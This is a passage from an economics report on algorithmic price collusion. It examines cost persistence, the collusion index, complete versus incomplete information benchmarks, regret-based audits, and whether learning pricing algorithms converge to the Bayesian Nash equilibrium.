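The schemes so far assume that a seller's cost in one period is unrelated to its cost in the next. That is unlikely for a program that changes its prices every hour, since a seller's supply contract may last a year. Frequent pricing makes sellers more patient, because the next period comes sooner, but it also makes their costs more persistent from one period to the next. Athey and Bagwell (2008), in *Collusion With Persistent Cost Shocks*, studied how these two effects interact.

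In the working-paper version, Athey and Bagwell describe a simple scheme that shows the problem. In odd periods, sellers report their costs and the cheaper one sells more. In even periods, they ignore costs and the seller that gave up sales gets them back. Suppose a seller with a cost of 90 gives up half a sale at a margin of 30, worth 15, and gets half a sale back in the next period:

| Chance that a seller's cost stays the same | Expected margin on the repaid sale | Value of the repayment before discounting |
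|---|---|---|
| 50% (a new draw each period) | 60 | 30 |
| 90% | 36 | 18 |
| 100% | 30 | 15 |

If the cost has a 90 per cent chance of staying the same, the seller tells the truth only if profit next period is worth at least 5/6 of the same profit today. If the cost never changes, any discounting makes the repayment too small to keep the seller truthful. The cartel could move fewer sales in odd periods, but it would then lose as much in even periods, by using the high-cost seller, as it had saved in odd ones.

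Athey and Bagwell proved a more general result for permanent costs that can take any value in a range. Under the same condition on F(c)/f(c), patient sellers do best by charging the same high price and splitting the market, even if they can treat each other differently based on past behaviour. If costs change occasionally, it is worth shifting some sales to the seller with the lower cost. With two possible costs, sellers can earn as much as if they knew each other's costs, but only if they are patient relative to how long costs last. In a supplement to the 2008 paper, Athey and Bagwell show that a fixed price can still be best when demand responds only slightly to price.

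When costs persist, sellers also regain a motive to exaggerate them. A high-cost seller in a cartel wants to appear low-cost so that it gets more sales, but a low-cost seller wants to appear high-cost so that its rivals charge more later. If costs are permanent and the lowest-cost seller makes every sale, profits are no higher than in one-shot competition. An equilibrium like this doesn't exist if sellers are too patient, because low-cost sellers gain too much from imitating high-cost ones at the start.

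All of this assumes that the sellers' costs are unrelated. If costs tend to move together, collusion may be easier, because the cartel can compare reports and punish a seller whose report differs from the others.

### What the folk theorem settles

The folk theorem is a family of results about repeated games. Roughly, if players are patient enough, any feasible set of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. In a pricing game with known costs, these payoffs range from competitive profits to monopoly profits.

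Private information makes the theorem harder to prove because players can't always tell whether someone has cheated. In 1994, Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin proved a version that covers many such games. As Athey and colleagues note, it implies that if sellers who draw new, independent costs each period are patient enough, they can get as close as they like to the profits they would earn with known costs. Private costs alone therefore don't prevent nearly perfect collusion.

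This is consistent with the case for fixed prices, because the 1994 theorem allows schemes that favour one seller over another in the future, whereas Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico allowed only schemes that treat sellers alike. The theorem also describes what happens as sellers' patience becomes unlimited, and a given pair of sellers may be far from that limit. Athey and Bagwell point out that it doesn't apply when private information persists, which is probably the usual case for production costs.

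The theorem also doesn't imply that sellers will collude. With new costs in each period, repeating the one-shot equilibrium forever is still an equilibrium, however patient the sellers are. The theorem doesn't explain how sellers would settle on one of the many equilibria, or why some pricing algorithms have reached high prices in experiments.

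## Why is complete information used as the benchmark?

Researchers must decide what the competitive price is before they can say that pricing programs reached high prices. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) note in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* that the literature uses the Nash equilibrium of a single round as its baseline. This baseline nearly always assumes that sellers know every cost and capacity, even though the programs usually know none of them.

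### The collusion index

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) set the pattern for many later experiments. In it, two Q-learning programs compete in the logit market described earlier, where both sellers have a cost of 1, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.92. Each program keeps a table of estimates of the long-run profit from every price, given the prices both sellers charged in the previous period, and updates one entry after each period.

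The collusion index compares the programs' average profit with the profits at those two prices:

index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Each seller earns 0.223 per potential buyer at the competitive price and 0.337 at the monopoly price, so a profit of 0.320 gives an index of 0.85. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning settings, and the index ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. With the settings they studied most closely, the index was 0.85 for two sellers, 0.64 for three and 0.56 for four.

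The index measures profit but not how sellers achieved it, so Calvano and colleagues also forced one program to cut its price. The other program cut its own price in the next period, and the first program usually earned 3 to 4 per cent less profit than it would have without the forced cut. The researchers count high prices as collusion only if this kind of punishment sustains them.

Zero on the index is also approximate. The programs could choose from only 15 prices, and the exact competitive price was not one of them. Sellers would score 0.12 at the nearest available price above it and −0.02 at the nearest one below. Programs with no memory, which can't punish anyone, scored only slightly higher than this rounding would explain.

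Researchers still use the index. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) defines a version for sellers that choose quantities. It equals 0 at the Nash benchmark and 1 at the highest joint profit.

### What the analyst knows and what the programs know

An analyst must know both sellers' costs and qualities and the demand formula to calculate the index. Calvano and colleagues' programs started with none of this information and received only past prices and their own profits. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, Zhao and Berman (2025) likewise compare their programs with sellers under complete information, although the programs are given no information about demand or how the advertising auction works.

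Sellers can reach a Nash equilibrium even if they don't know each other's costs. In the logit market, for example, a seller that sees its rival's price can find its own best price by trial and error.

The programs' lack of information also differs from incomplete information in Harsanyi's sense. In the main experiment, each seller had the same cost in every period, so it had only one type. Calvano and colleagues also ran a version with random demand, but neither program received the demand level before setting its price, so neither had private information. The index fell to 0.80 when demand varied slightly and to 0.70 when it varied more.

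Complete information is a sensible benchmark for a market where sellers' private information never changes. It is harder to defend when each seller privately learns its new cost or stock level before setting its price. Researchers use it more widely for several reasons, some better than others.

### Are these equilibria easier to compute?

With logit demand and two known costs, an analyst solves two equations for two prices. If each seller could have any of ten costs, there would be 20 prices to find, each depending on all ten of the rival's possible prices. The analyst would also have to choose a probability for each cost. When costs are known, a simple method often works. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) starts from random prices and repeatedly replaces each seller's price with its best response until the prices stop changing.

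Capacity limits remove much of this advantage. When sellers know each other's capacities, they often set prices at random in equilibrium, and with three sellers there can be infinitely many equilibria. In Fabra and Llobet's pay-as-bid auction, where each seller knows only its own capacity, a seller instead sets a single price for each capacity it could have.

Analysts can also make mistakes when capacities are known. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied a market with two sellers that have no costs and can each supply 0.6 units, where buyers want 1 − p units at price p. They took zero as the competitive price because the two sellers together can supply more than buyers want even at that price. But if one seller charges zero, the other can charge 0.20, sell 0.20 units to the remaining buyers and earn 0.04,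 so it is not an equilibrium for both to charge zero.

The equilibrium is in fact mixed, with prices between about 0.07 and 0.20 and a profit of 0.04 for each seller. Since the monopoly profit is 0.125 each, an index that sets competitive profit at zero would give these sellers a score of 0.32 even though they are competing. (This correction is an original calculation.) Deng and colleagues report that their deep-learning programs always colluded in this market, but some of what they counted as collusion may have been ordinary competition.

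### Changing one thing at a time

Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner give a stronger reason for the benchmark. In a simulation, researchers know the costs and the demand formula, so they can change either and recalculate the competitive price. Economists who study real markets can rarely do this.

When Calvano and colleagues lowered one seller's cost from 1 to 0.25 and left the other's at 1, for example, the index fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Because they knew both costs, they could see that the less efficient seller was getting a disproportionate share of the gains. Joint profit is highest when the efficient seller expands and the other contracts, so this division explains part of the fall. If they hadn't known the costs, they might have concluded only that unequal sellers find it harder to coordinate.

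In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, known costs also helped Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) compare ways of using language models as sellers. Models that were given the full price history and named one price each period could keep prices high. Models that were given summaries and chose a distribution of prices every 25 periods moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other. Costs and demand were the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference.

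Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner also argue that if programs collude in a simple market, this strongly indicates that they could collude in more complicated ones. Even if that is right, collusion in those markets may not raise prices. In Zhao and Berman's model, sellers also bid for advertising. When buyers find it hard to search, competition drives up these bids, and the cost of advertising raises prices. The programs learned to bid less, so they earned more and charged less than they would have under complete-information competition. An index based on profit would therefore be positive in this market, even though one based on price would be negative.

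### Do rivals' costs become known over time?

If costs rarely change, sellers may eventually work out their rivals' costs. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner cite a report that the average price on Amazon changed every ten minutes in 2018. At that rate, a seller would see more than 50,000 of its rival's prices during a one-year supply contract. Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2024), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, note that airlines can follow competitors' inventories as well as their ticket prices in real time through shared booking systems.

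But inferring a rival's cost from its price requires an assumption about how the rival sets that price. The earlier pricing formula implies that a competitive seller's cost in the logit market is its price minus 0.25/(1 − s), where s is its share of buyers. If the rival charges 1.47 and serves 47 per cent of buyers, the formula correctly gives a cost of 1. If both sellers charge the monopoly price, each serves about 36.5 per cent, and the formula gives a cost of 1.53 instead of 1. An observer who assumes competition will therefore mistake a cartel for two high-cost sellers, however long it watches.

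Calvano and colleagues' programs also took a long time to settle down, averaging 850,000 periods at the midpoint of the experiments' settings. With a new price every ten minutes, that would take 16 years, and few supply contracts last that long. Hotel room availability and wind output change from day to day, so yesterday's prices reveal even less about them. Long observation is therefore a good reason to treat stable costs as known, but not to ignore private information that keeps changing.

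### Mixed equilibria and slight private information

The last reason comes from Harsanyi's 1973 purification theorem. In almost every game with known payoffs and a finite number of choices, each player's mixed strategy is the limit of a pure strategy in a game with slight private information.

The capacity game is a good example, although prices in it can take any value. Suppose buyers want 1 unit and will pay up to 1 for it, and two sellers without costs can each supply 0.7. The cheaper seller sells 0.7 units and the other sells 0.3. In the mixed equilibrium each seller earns 0.3, and the chance that a seller charges no more than p is

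F(p) = (0.7p − 0.3) / (0.4p)

for prices from 0.43 to 1.

Now suppose each seller has a small private cost that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to ε. Let u be the chance that the rival's cost is lower, so that the seller's own cost is uε. If prices rise with cost, the seller's average sales are 0.7 − 0.4u. The seller with the highest cost always loses to its rival, so it charges 1, sells 0.3 units and earns 0.3(1 − ε). As in the cartel model, profit must rise by average sales times the cost saving as cost falls. These two facts fix the profit at every cost. Dividing it by average sales and adding the cost gives the price:

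p = [0.3 + 0.2ε(1 − u²)] / (0.7 − 0.4u)

As ε approaches zero, this becomes p = 0.3/(0.7 − 0.4u). Solving for u gives exactly the F(p) of the mixed equilibrium.

| Chance that the rival's cost is lower | Price if costs range up to 0.10 | Price if costs range up to 0.01 | Matching point in the mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.457 | 0.431 | 0.429 |
| 0.25 | 0.531 | 0.503 | 0.500 |
| 0.50 | 0.630 | 0.603 | 0.600 |
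| 0.75 | 0.772 | 0.752 | 0.750 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Each seller here has one best price given its cost, so it doesn't randomize. Its rival can't see that cost, and so faces nearly the same spread of prices as in the mixed equilibrium. *Purification* (Lubensky, 2014) gives a similar example with two shops, where some customers are loyal and others compare prices.

A slight difference in capacity has the same effect. If costs are zero and each seller's private capacity lies between 0.69 and 0.71, Fabra and Llobet's rule gives a price of about 0.61 at a capacity of 0.70, close to the 0.60 in the middle of the table. Prices fall as capacity rises, instead of rising with cost, but their distribution is almost the same. An analyst who sees only the prices couldn't tell which kind of private information produced them.

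The purification theorem supports the complete-information benchmark only when sellers' private differences are small. If costs range up to 0.10, the middle price is 5 per cent higher than in the mixed equilibrium, and the gap grows as the range widens. The theorem doesn't justify assuming that everyone knows the hotels' vacancies when one has 20 empty rooms and another has 200.

In practice, programs like those of Calvano and colleagues also can't draw prices at random once they stop experimenting, because they then always charge the price with the highest estimated profit. They could still follow the rule in the table if each program's input included a small cost of its own that changed each period, but in the experiments their costs never change.

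### Limited stock over 20 periods

Friedrich and colleagues studied two sellers that each have a fixed stock to sell within 20 periods, as airlines have before a flight. Up to 1,000 buyers arrive each period, and qualities, costs and tastes are the same as in Calvano and colleagues' market. Each seller starts with 8,800 units, enough to sell 440 a period. When a seller runs out, its buyers choose between the other seller and buying nothing.

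Without stock limits, the competitive price would be 1.471 and each seller would need about 471 units a period. A seller with only 440 units gains less from undercutting, so the competitive price rises to 1.693. The monopoly price stays at 1.925 because each seller sells only 365 units a period at that price.

There is no formula for these prices, so Friedrich and colleagues computed them. They assumed that each seller chooses all 20 prices in advance and can't plan to sell more than its stock. A program then repeatedly updated each seller's prices, while holding the other's fixed, until the prices stopped changing. The program searches only near its current solution and can miss a better one, so they ran it from several starting points.

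They trained 100 pairs of sellers with each of two learning methods. PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the probability of charging each price. DQN (deep Q-network) is a form of Q-learning that replaces the table with a neural network. With both methods, prices first fell to the competitive level and then gradually rose.

| What the sellers can see | Index with PPO | Index with DQN |
|---|---|---|
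| Last prices, both stocks and the time | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| The same, but not the rival's stock | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| The same, but not the time | 0.36 | 0.19 |

These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Calvano and colleagues, because Friedrich and colleagues calculate the index separately for each seller and then combine the two results in a way that penalises one-sided gains. If one seller scores 0 and the other 0.2, the combined index is 0.05 instead of 0.1.

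After training, DQN sellers raised their prices during the 20 periods and cut them near the end, when there was little time left to punish a rival. When Friedrich and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price early on, both soon returned to high prices. The seller that cut its price neither gained nor lost from the cut, and its rival lost only 0.2 per cent of its profit. This punishment is much weaker than the one Calvano and colleagues found.

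Hiding the rival's stock barely changed the index, but this doesn't tell us much about private information. Both sellers started every run with the same 8,800 units, and prices determined sales with no randomness, so a seller could learn roughly how much stock its rival would have at each stage. To test private capacity, the experimenters would have to draw each seller's starting stock at random and show it only to that seller. They would also need a benchmark with a price for each level of stock.

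The choice of benchmark greatly affects the index in this market. If an analyst left out the stock limits and used 1.471 as the competitive price, sellers that charge 1.693 would have an index of about 0.69, and the PPO sellers' index would rise from 0.43 to about 0.82.

Even the price of 1.693 may not be an exact equilibrium. Suppose one seller charges 1.693 throughout and the other charges 1.81. The lower-priced seller runs out after 17 periods, and the other then serves the market alone for the last three. The higher-priced seller earns about 6,140 in total, compared with about 6,040 if both charge 1.693. These figures are this report's own calculations from the published demand formula. The computed solution does not include this possibility because it leaves out the change in a seller's demand when its rival runs out. The gain is only 1.6 per cent of profit, but it equals about 0.14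 on the index because competitive and monopoly profits are close together. Some of the measured collusion could therefore come from the benchmark.

### Honest sellers that seem to collude

Even a correctly calculated benchmark can be wrong. In the earlier example, demand is linear and the two sellers have private costs, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the sellers play the one-shot equilibrium and don't collude, their combined profit averages 1/9 and the market price averages 5/9.

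An analyst who uses the complete-information benchmark would expect a profit of 5/48 and a price of 7/12. A monopolist that owned both sellers would always use the one with the lower cost, earning 1/8 and charging 2/3 on average. The profit index for honest sellers is therefore

(1/9 − 5/48) / (1/8 − 5/48) = 1/3

It suggests that the sellers are a third of the way to a perfect cartel. The same index built on prices is

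(5/9 − 7/12) / (2/3 − 7/12) = −1/3

By this measure, the sellers appear more competitive than the competitive benchmark. The two measures give different results because, when sellers can't see their rivals' costs, the average price in this market is lower but profit is higher.

When an analyst wrongly assumes that sellers know each other's private information, the resulting error depends on the market. All the figures in the table are original calculations of what happens under this assumption with two honest sellers, using examples from earlier sections.

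| Market | Profit index | Price index |
|---|---|---|
| Same good, independent costs, linear demand | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Same good, one common cost, linear demand | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Posted prices, private capacities from 0.5 to 0.9, fixed demand | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Logit demand, each cost either 1 or 1.20 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The error is largest when sellers share a common cost, because they would then earn no profit if costs were known. It is small with logit demand, which many pricing experiments use, so modest private costs in Calvano and colleagues' market would explain little of an index of 0.85. An index of 0.3 in a market for identical goods is much weaker evidence of collusion.

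Replacing the random costs with their average would be even worse. If both sellers always had a cost of 0.5, the competitive profit would be zero and the monopoly profit 1/16. Honest sellers with private, independent costs would then have a profit index of 16/9, well above that of a perfect cartel.

In Fabra and Llobet's uniform-price auction, the index may be undefined. If sellers with known capacities coordinate on who bids low, the price is at the cap even without a cartel. The competitive and monopoly benchmarks are then equal, so the index's denominator is zero.

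### What a better benchmark would need

A better benchmark would start from what each seller knew when it set its price. The analyst would need a record of that information, the distribution of each seller's private information, and any link between the sellers' costs. The bottom of the scale would then be the profit in the Bayesian Nash equilibrium. If there were several equilibria, the analyst would have to report a range.

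The top of the scale also depends on what is known about costs. In the example with independent costs, the monopoly profit of 1/8 assumes that someone knows both costs and always picks the cheaper seller. A cartel whose members can't check each other's costs may earn less. Even if the analyst keeps 1/8, moving the bottom of the scale from 5/48 to 1/9 shortens it by a third, so the same measurement error changes the index by 50% more.

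An auditor can also check each seller's decisions without calculating an equilibrium price. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) proposes a test based on calibrated regret. For each price a seller charged, the auditor calculates how much more the seller would have earned by charging some other price on all those occasions. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) explains why the auditor should check each price separately. Two sellers can charge more than competitive sellers would even if neither would have earned more by charging any single fixed price throughout, but they can't if neither has any calibrated regret.

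This approach allows for private information. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) includes sellers with private signals about demand and doesn't treat pricing based on those signals as collusion. In the example with independent costs, an honest seller with a cost of 0.25 charges 0.50, and no other price would earn it more on average. The seller would pass the test even though its profit index suggests collusion.

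Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, also favour statistical tests and question whether Nash equilibrium should be the standard for competition. They prove that in some games, a broad class of learning algorithms stays away from every Nash equilibrium even when no player has calibrated regret. They built those games to be difficult, so the proof is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary markets.

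Regret tests still need information about costs. In the logit market, when both sellers charge 1.925, a cartel member with a cost of 1 could earn more by cutting its price. If it claimed a cost of 1.53, its best price would be 1.925 and it would pass the test. An auditor would have to check the seller's invoices, or at least limit the costs it may claim.

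## Can pricing algorithms learn the incomplete-information equilibrium?

An economist who knows how costs are distributed can use a learning algorithm to calculate the Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Separate sellers might also reach it by trial and error, but the economist's success is little evidence that they would. The economist's program controls every seller's pricing rule and can simulate as many markets as it needs, while a separate seller knows only its own cost and what it has seen in the market.

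### Calculating a whole pricing rule

When costs are private and can take any value in a range, the analyst has to find a price for every possible cost. A few cost distributions give an exact formula. For others, the analyst can try to solve the differential equation numerically, but Höhener and Bichler note that the results can be sensitive to the starting point when bidders differ.

Learning methods describe the pricing rule with a limited set of numbers and improve them step by step. Suppose two sellers face linear demand, and each has a cost that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The analyst considers only straight-line rules, p(c) = 1 − x(1 − c), where x is the slope. If both sellers use slope x and one raises its own slope slightly, its expected profit changes at the rate (2 − 3x)/4. At x = 1, both sellers price at cost and the rate is −0.25, so a seller gains from a lower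 slope, which means higher prices. A program using gradient ascent lowers both sellers' slopes a little and repeats the calculation. If each step is 0.4 times the rate, the slope goes from 1 to 0.90, 0.83 and 0.78, and approaches the equilibrium value of 2/3.

A pricing rule that isn't a straight line takes more numbers to describe. Neural Pseudogradient Ascent uses a neural network that takes a cost and returns a price, and the program adjusts the network's weights instead of a slope. A tiny price rise almost never changes who wins a single simulated sale, so judging the rise by that sale alone would make higher prices look better than they are. The program therefore tries many slightly altered networks and moves towards those that earn more on average.

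Simultaneous Online Dual Averaging instead allows only a limited number of costs and prices. With 20 of each, a strategy is a table of 400 probabilities. The program calculates what each price would earn at each cost against the rival's current table, adds the result to a running score, and shifts probability towards prices with high scores.

Both methods recover the known equilibria in standard test cases. But a method that converges in one run might cycle forever from another starting point, and checking afterwards that no seller could gain from any other rule can take a lot of computing. A proof of convergence would rule out the cycling.

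### Why the usual proof fails

Such proofs often rely on the Minty condition. At any pricing rule, each seller could raise its profit by adjusting its prices in some direction. The condition requires that these adjustments never point away from the equilibrium on balance. For straight-line rules in the example, the test is to multiply the error in the slope by the rate at which profit changes:

(x − 2/3) × (2 − 3x)/4 = −(3/4) × (x − 2/3)²

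This is never positive, so the condition holds.

Höhener and Bichler proved that the condition fails when sellers can use rules of other shapes, even among rules arbitrarily close to the equilibrium. Their counterexample changes how fast prices rise with cost over a small range of costs. For instance, sellers could follow the equilibrium rule except that their prices rise half as fast for costs from 0 to 0.1 and one and a half times as fast from 0.1 to 0.2. The table applies this rule to the example.

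| Seller's cost | Equilibrium price | Price under the bent rule | Rate at which expected profit changes as the price rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.367 | 0.350 | −0.25 |
| 0.15 | 0.433 | 0.417 | +0.11 |

Both prices are below the equilibrium by the same amount. At a cost of 0.05, the pricing rule is flat, so many rivals charge nearly the same price. A seller gains by undercutting them, which moves its price further from the equilibrium. At a cost of 0.15, the rule is steep and few rivals charge similar prices, so a seller gains by raising its price. The first effect is stronger, and averaged over all costs, the adjustments move prices away from the equilibrium.

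A coarse approximation can hide this problem. In the example, the condition holds if the rule has one straight segment, but fails with two if the rule is allowed to be nearly flat in places.

### Another way to measure progress

When the Minty condition fails, the ordinary distance from the equilibrium can grow for a while, but learning may still converge. Suppose x and y now stand for two errors in a pricing rule, and learning changes x at the rate 4y − x and y at the rate −y. If both errors start at 1, x grows at first, and so does x² + y². But x² + 16y² falls at the rate

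2(x − 2y)² + 24y²

This is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative, and it is zero only when both errors are zero. Both errors must therefore disappear. A measure that always falls like this and is zero only at the equilibrium is called a Lyapunov function.

Höhener and Bichler used a computer to search for such functions. In their model, sellers of the same good have independent private costs and use pricing rules made of two to four straight segments. The computer looks for a polynomial in the slopes whose rate of decrease can be written with sums of squares, given the limits on the slopes. An exact solution would prove that learning converges from every permitted starting rule. The proof would also cover programs that have only noisy estimates of how profit changes, as long as the estimates are right on average and the learning steps shrink at a suitable rate.

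The tests covered 27 markets, which combined two, three or four sellers with three cost distributions and three types of demand. Each market had versions with two, three or four segments, making 81 games. Combining each game with three versions of gradient learning made 243 systems. Höhener and Bichler proved that the Minty condition fails in 37 of the games, and so in 111 of the systems, but they don't claim that it holds in the rest.

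| How the size of each step depends on the slope | Systems | Quadratic function found | Degree 4 | Degree 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (Euclidean) | 81 | 81 | 0 | 0 |
| In proportion to the slope (entropic) | 81 | 77 | 4 | 0 |
| In proportion to its square (Burg) | 81 | 47 | 26 | 8 |

The search returned a candidate function for every system, and the candidates were no more complicated on average where the Minty condition was known to fail. In six systems the required rate of decrease had been rounded to zero, so those candidates can show at most that the measure never rises. The rate is positive in the other 237, but in 15 of those it is below 0.00001, so small numerical errors matter more. The solver works with rounded numbers, and Höhener and Bichler don't treat its success as proof that any particular system converges.

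These results can't be applied to independent sellers, because all the sellers in the model share one set of slopes. When the program improves one seller's rule, the others get the new rule too. With straight-line rules in the first example, this sharing makes no difference, because two sellers who each adjust their own slope also end up at 2/3 (an original calculation), but the same can't be assumed for bent rules. The equilibrium in every test was also a straight line that the researchers already knew, so the method was easy to check, but harder cases were not tested.

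### Sellers who learn separately

A seller on a large online platform usually sees only the profit from the price it charged, and Bichler and colleagues point out that it often knows little about demand or its rivals' strategies. It therefore has to learn by trying different prices. Computer scientists judge such learning by regret, which is how much more the seller would have earned per period by charging the best single price throughout. A no-regret algorithm brings regret down to zero over time, whatever the rivals do.

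This standard is too weak for a seller whose cost keeps changing. In the example with linear demand, suppose the rival follows the equilibrium rule. The best single price is 2/3, which earns 0.028 per period on average. A seller that always charged 2/3 would have no regret, even though it would sell at a loss whenever its cost was above 2/3. It could earn 0.056 by adjusting its price to its cost. It should therefore measure its regret separately at each cost.

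The simplest way to do this is to run a separate learning algorithm for each cost, but that takes longer. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* gives upper limits on regret for a seller with k possible prices after n periods. As a share of the highest possible profit, the limit is 2.63 × √(k ln k / n) if the seller sees only its own profit. If it can also work out what every other price would have earned, the limit is 2 × √(ln k / n). The table shows roughly how many periods are needed to guarantee regret of at most 5 per cent with 15 prices.

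| What the seller can work out after each period | One cost | Ten equally likely costs, learned separately |
|---|---|---|
| Only the profit from its own price | 112,000 | 1,120,000 |
| The profit from every price | 4,300 | 43,000 |

Learning is usually faster than these worst-case figures suggest. A seller may also not need to learn separately for each cost. If costs are independent and the seller knows the demand formula, then after seeing its rival's price it can calculate what each of its own prices would have earned at all ten costs. It can then use every period to improve its pricing at every cost, and the guarantee again holds after about 4,300 periods. Private costs therefore slow learning much less when sellers can see each other's prices.

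### What no regret leads to

Low regret for each seller doesn't guarantee that the sellers reach a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Swap regret is a stricter measure because it checks each price separately, like the auditor's regret test described earlier. Contextual swap regret also checks each private signal separately. If contextual swap regret goes to zero for every seller, the record of their prices approaches the set of Bayes-correlated equilibria.

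Such an equilibrium works as if a mediator who knew every seller's cost privately recommended a price to each, and no seller could gain by ignoring its recommendation. The set of these equilibria includes the Bayesian Nash equilibria for every possible assumption about what sellers know. It therefore includes the known-cost outcome, in which the lower-cost seller charges its rival's cost. Learners with independent costs couldn't reach that outcome, because they can't infer the rival's current cost from their data. But their prices could still become correlated through a shared history, so the theorem doesn't narrow the possible outcomes to the equilibrium an economist would calculate.

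The theorem also applies to the whole record of play rather than the latest prices. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, two players who each respond to the other's last move cycle through the same six pairs of moves forever. The frequencies of those pairs form a correlated equilibrium, even though both players keep changing their moves. An auditor who looked at only one week of prices from a market that cycles like this could easily misjudge it.

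A rival that knows which algorithm a seller uses may also be able to exploit that seller. When payoffs are known, an algorithm with no swap regret gives the seller enough protection, because in the long run the rival gains no more than it could by announcing a strategy in advance and sticking to it. With private information, the algorithm must meet stronger conditions. Braverman and colleagues showed in 2018 that a seller can take all of a buyer's gains from trade if the buyer uses a common type of algorithm that favours whatever has paid best on average so far.

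### Learning how rivals' costs are distributed

Sellers could instead keep Harsanyi's framework and learn the distribution of types from data. In *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution*, sellers get new types every round, drawn from a fixed distribution that none of them knows. Each seller starts with its own beliefs about this distribution, and they all know each other's beliefs. They play the Bayesian Nash equilibrium that follows from those beliefs, then see everyone's types and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

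In the earlier market where only B's cost is private, A charges 116 + 8q if it believes B has a high cost with probability q. Suppose the true probability is 0.8, and A initially considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely.

| Rounds observed | High costs seen | A's estimate of q | A's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 120.00 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.75 | 122.00 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.794 | 122.35 |
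| Unlimited | 80 per cent | 0.80 | 122.40 |

The paper proves that the error in the sellers' pricing rules shrinks in proportion to 1/√t after t rounds, so halving it takes four times as much data. The result requires, among other things, a condition much like the strong monotonicity described earlier.

Sellers can handle uncertainty about the distribution of costs in two ways. Suppose the chance of a high cost is the same for every seller, either 80 per cent or 20 per cent, and a seller initially thinks the two cases equally likely. It then draws a high cost. If it considers each case separately and keeps the even odds, it puts the chance of a high-cost rival at 50 per cent. If it combines the cases into one forecast, its own high cost counts as evidence for the 80 per cent case, and the chance of a high-cost rival rises to 68 per cent. The two methods lead to different prices at first,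 but the gap disappears as data accumulate.

The assumption that types become public after every round is hard to defend when types are costs, because competitors rarely publish them. Inferring costs from prices would be circular, because a rival's pricing rule depends on the beliefs the seller is trying to form. It would also give sellers a reason to signal through their prices, which the model rules out by assuming that each seller cares only about the current round. The assumption of public types fits best where a public body reports them afterwards, as a grid operator might do for wind output.

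### Evidence from learning sellers and bidders

Much of the research on algorithmic collusion uses sellers whose costs never change. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) trained two sellers with equal, constant costs and no private information in a market with logit demand. They used soft actor-critic learning, in which one neural network chooses prices and another estimates their long-run value. The sellers could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, or about six years if each period lasts an hour, while earlier experiments with Q-learning took around a million periods. In 36 per cent of simulations, the threat of punishment made a one-period price cut unprofitable.

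The method is well suited to private costs, although the result is not direct evidence about them. Allowing ten possible costs would make a Q-learning program's table ten times as large. Soft actor-critic learns a continuous function, so what it learns at one cost would also affect its prices at nearby costs.

Bidders in online advertising auctions do have private information, since each knows what an advertisement is worth to it. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* reports plentiful evidence that regular bidders in these auctions don't play the one-shot equilibrium. Their bids move in cycles and appear to be set by algorithms. Economists can still estimate the bidders' values by assuming only that the bidders have low regret. Noti and Syrgkanis found in 2021 that this approach predicted how bidders would respond to changes, such as a change in supply, better than standard methods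 did.

A test with private costs would give each seller a new, hidden cost each period. The table uses the earlier cartel example, in which costs range from 0 to 1 and buyers together want one unit at any price up to 1.

| What two sellers might learn | Price at a cost of 0 | Price at a cost of 0.50 | Price at a cost of 1 | Each seller's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Bayesian Nash equilibrium | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.167 |
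| To compete without using their cost data | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| To collude at a fixed price | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Such an experiment would show how prices change with cost as well as how high they are. Competition or a partly successful cartel could produce an average price of 0.75, but only competition would make prices rise steadily from 0.50 to 1.00 as costs rise.

### Does a seller need explicit beliefs?

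Sellers in Harsanyi's model have beliefs about their rivals' types. Most pricing programs have no such beliefs, but this need not matter when sellers' costs are private and independent. A seller's best price then depends on how often the rival charges more than each possible price, which the seller can estimate from the rival's past prices. In the example with linear demand, a rival that follows the equilibrium rule charges prices spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. A program for a seller with a cost of 0.25 could multiply the share of past prices above p by (p − 0.25) × (1 − p) and find that the result is highest at p = 0.50. This is the equilibrium price, and the calculation doesn't require an estimate of the rival's costs.

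Sellers that share a common cost have to allow for the winner's curse, and a program can learn to do this from its profits instead of by reasoning. If it records its actual profit after each sale, its records will show that low prices earn less than its first cost estimate implied, and it can then raise its prices. A program that calculates hypothetical profits from its first estimate would keep pricing too low.

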